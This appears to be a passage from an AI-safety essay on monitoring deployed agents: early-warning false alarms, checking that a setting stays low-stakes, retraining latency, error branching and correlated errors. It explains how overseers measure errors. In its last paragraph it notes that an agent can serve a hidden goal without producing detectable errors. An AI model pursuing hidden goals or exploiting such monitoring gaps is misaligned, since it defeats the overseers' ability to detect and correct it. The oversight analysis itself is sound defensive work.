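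Early warning signals have performed poorly on field data. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), Burthe and colleagues tested them on records of 55 kinds of aquatic organisms. For variance, 9 percent of the results were correct warnings, 53 percent were false alarms and 38 percent were missed changes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce the signals without ever reaching a tipping point. Some tipping points also occur without signals. If the first 999 errors do no damage, for example, there are no fluctuations in damage to measure.

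Combining several warning signs and setting a stricter alarm threshold can make warnings more reliable. In the population data from *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm set at one standard deviation gave more than 50 percent false positives. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations cut this to about 10 percent, and the alarm still caught up to 65 percent of collapses.

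Even at those rates, most alarms may be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI deployments are approaching a collapse. The alarm would correctly flag 13 of them and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. If a response always prevents the collapse, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when a collapse costs more than about 8.5 times as much as a response. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) likewise stresses the need to weigh the consequences of acting on warnings that may be wrong, and recommends predictions for a fixed period, which people can later check.

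### Checking that a setting is still low-stakes

A developer who relies on a low-stakes argument can monitor the quantities it depends on. To check whether one-step losses are growing, she could save copies of the agent's surroundings at different times, insert the same error into each, and let people or a trusted older system continue from there. She would then measure how much worse the final outcome is than without the error. To find a threshold past which harm rises suddenly, she would have to insert far more errors at once than the agent has made so far. She can run these tests on a database but not on public trust, which she cannot copy.

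The number of actions between retrainings can grow even if the schedule stays the same. If one agent acts once a second and its developer retrains it daily, the latency k is 86,400 actions. If she deploys a thousand copies, k becomes 86.4 million. With a stakes bound ρ of 10⁻⁹ of the total value, ρk rises from about 0.00009 to 0.09. She therefore needs to record how many actions all copies take between an error and the release of a version trained on the correction, including those taken before reviewers discover the error. To detect a loss in the system's ability to learn, she can also introduce a harmless new kind of task and count the actions until the system handles it well.

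To see whether errors multiply faster than people catch them, an overseer has to trace a random sample of errors and count how many further errors each one directly causes. The average count is R in the branching model, and if R is 1 or more, the total number of errors has no limit. If each error causes either two more or none, a sample of 100 gives R to within about 0.2, and getting within 0.05 takes a sample of about 1,500. The count has to include copies of errors outside the system, such as those in code that other projects have reused. The overseer should also compare the number of new errors per period with the number repaired, using deliberately planted errors to estimate how many the reviewers miss.

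An average error rate does not show whether errors correlate across runs. In runs of 1,000 actions with a one percent error rate, independent errors give a mean of 10 per run and a variance of about 10. If half the runs contain 20 errors and the rest none, the mean is the same but the variance is 100. A developer can also give two runs the same 10,000 tasks and count the tasks both fail. If each run fails one percent of the tasks independently, both will fail about one task, but if they share all their errors, both will fail 100. Hard tasks also cause some overlap, so the developer should compare tasks of similar difficulty. She would also have to record choices that are not errors, because an agent can serve a hidden goal without making errors.
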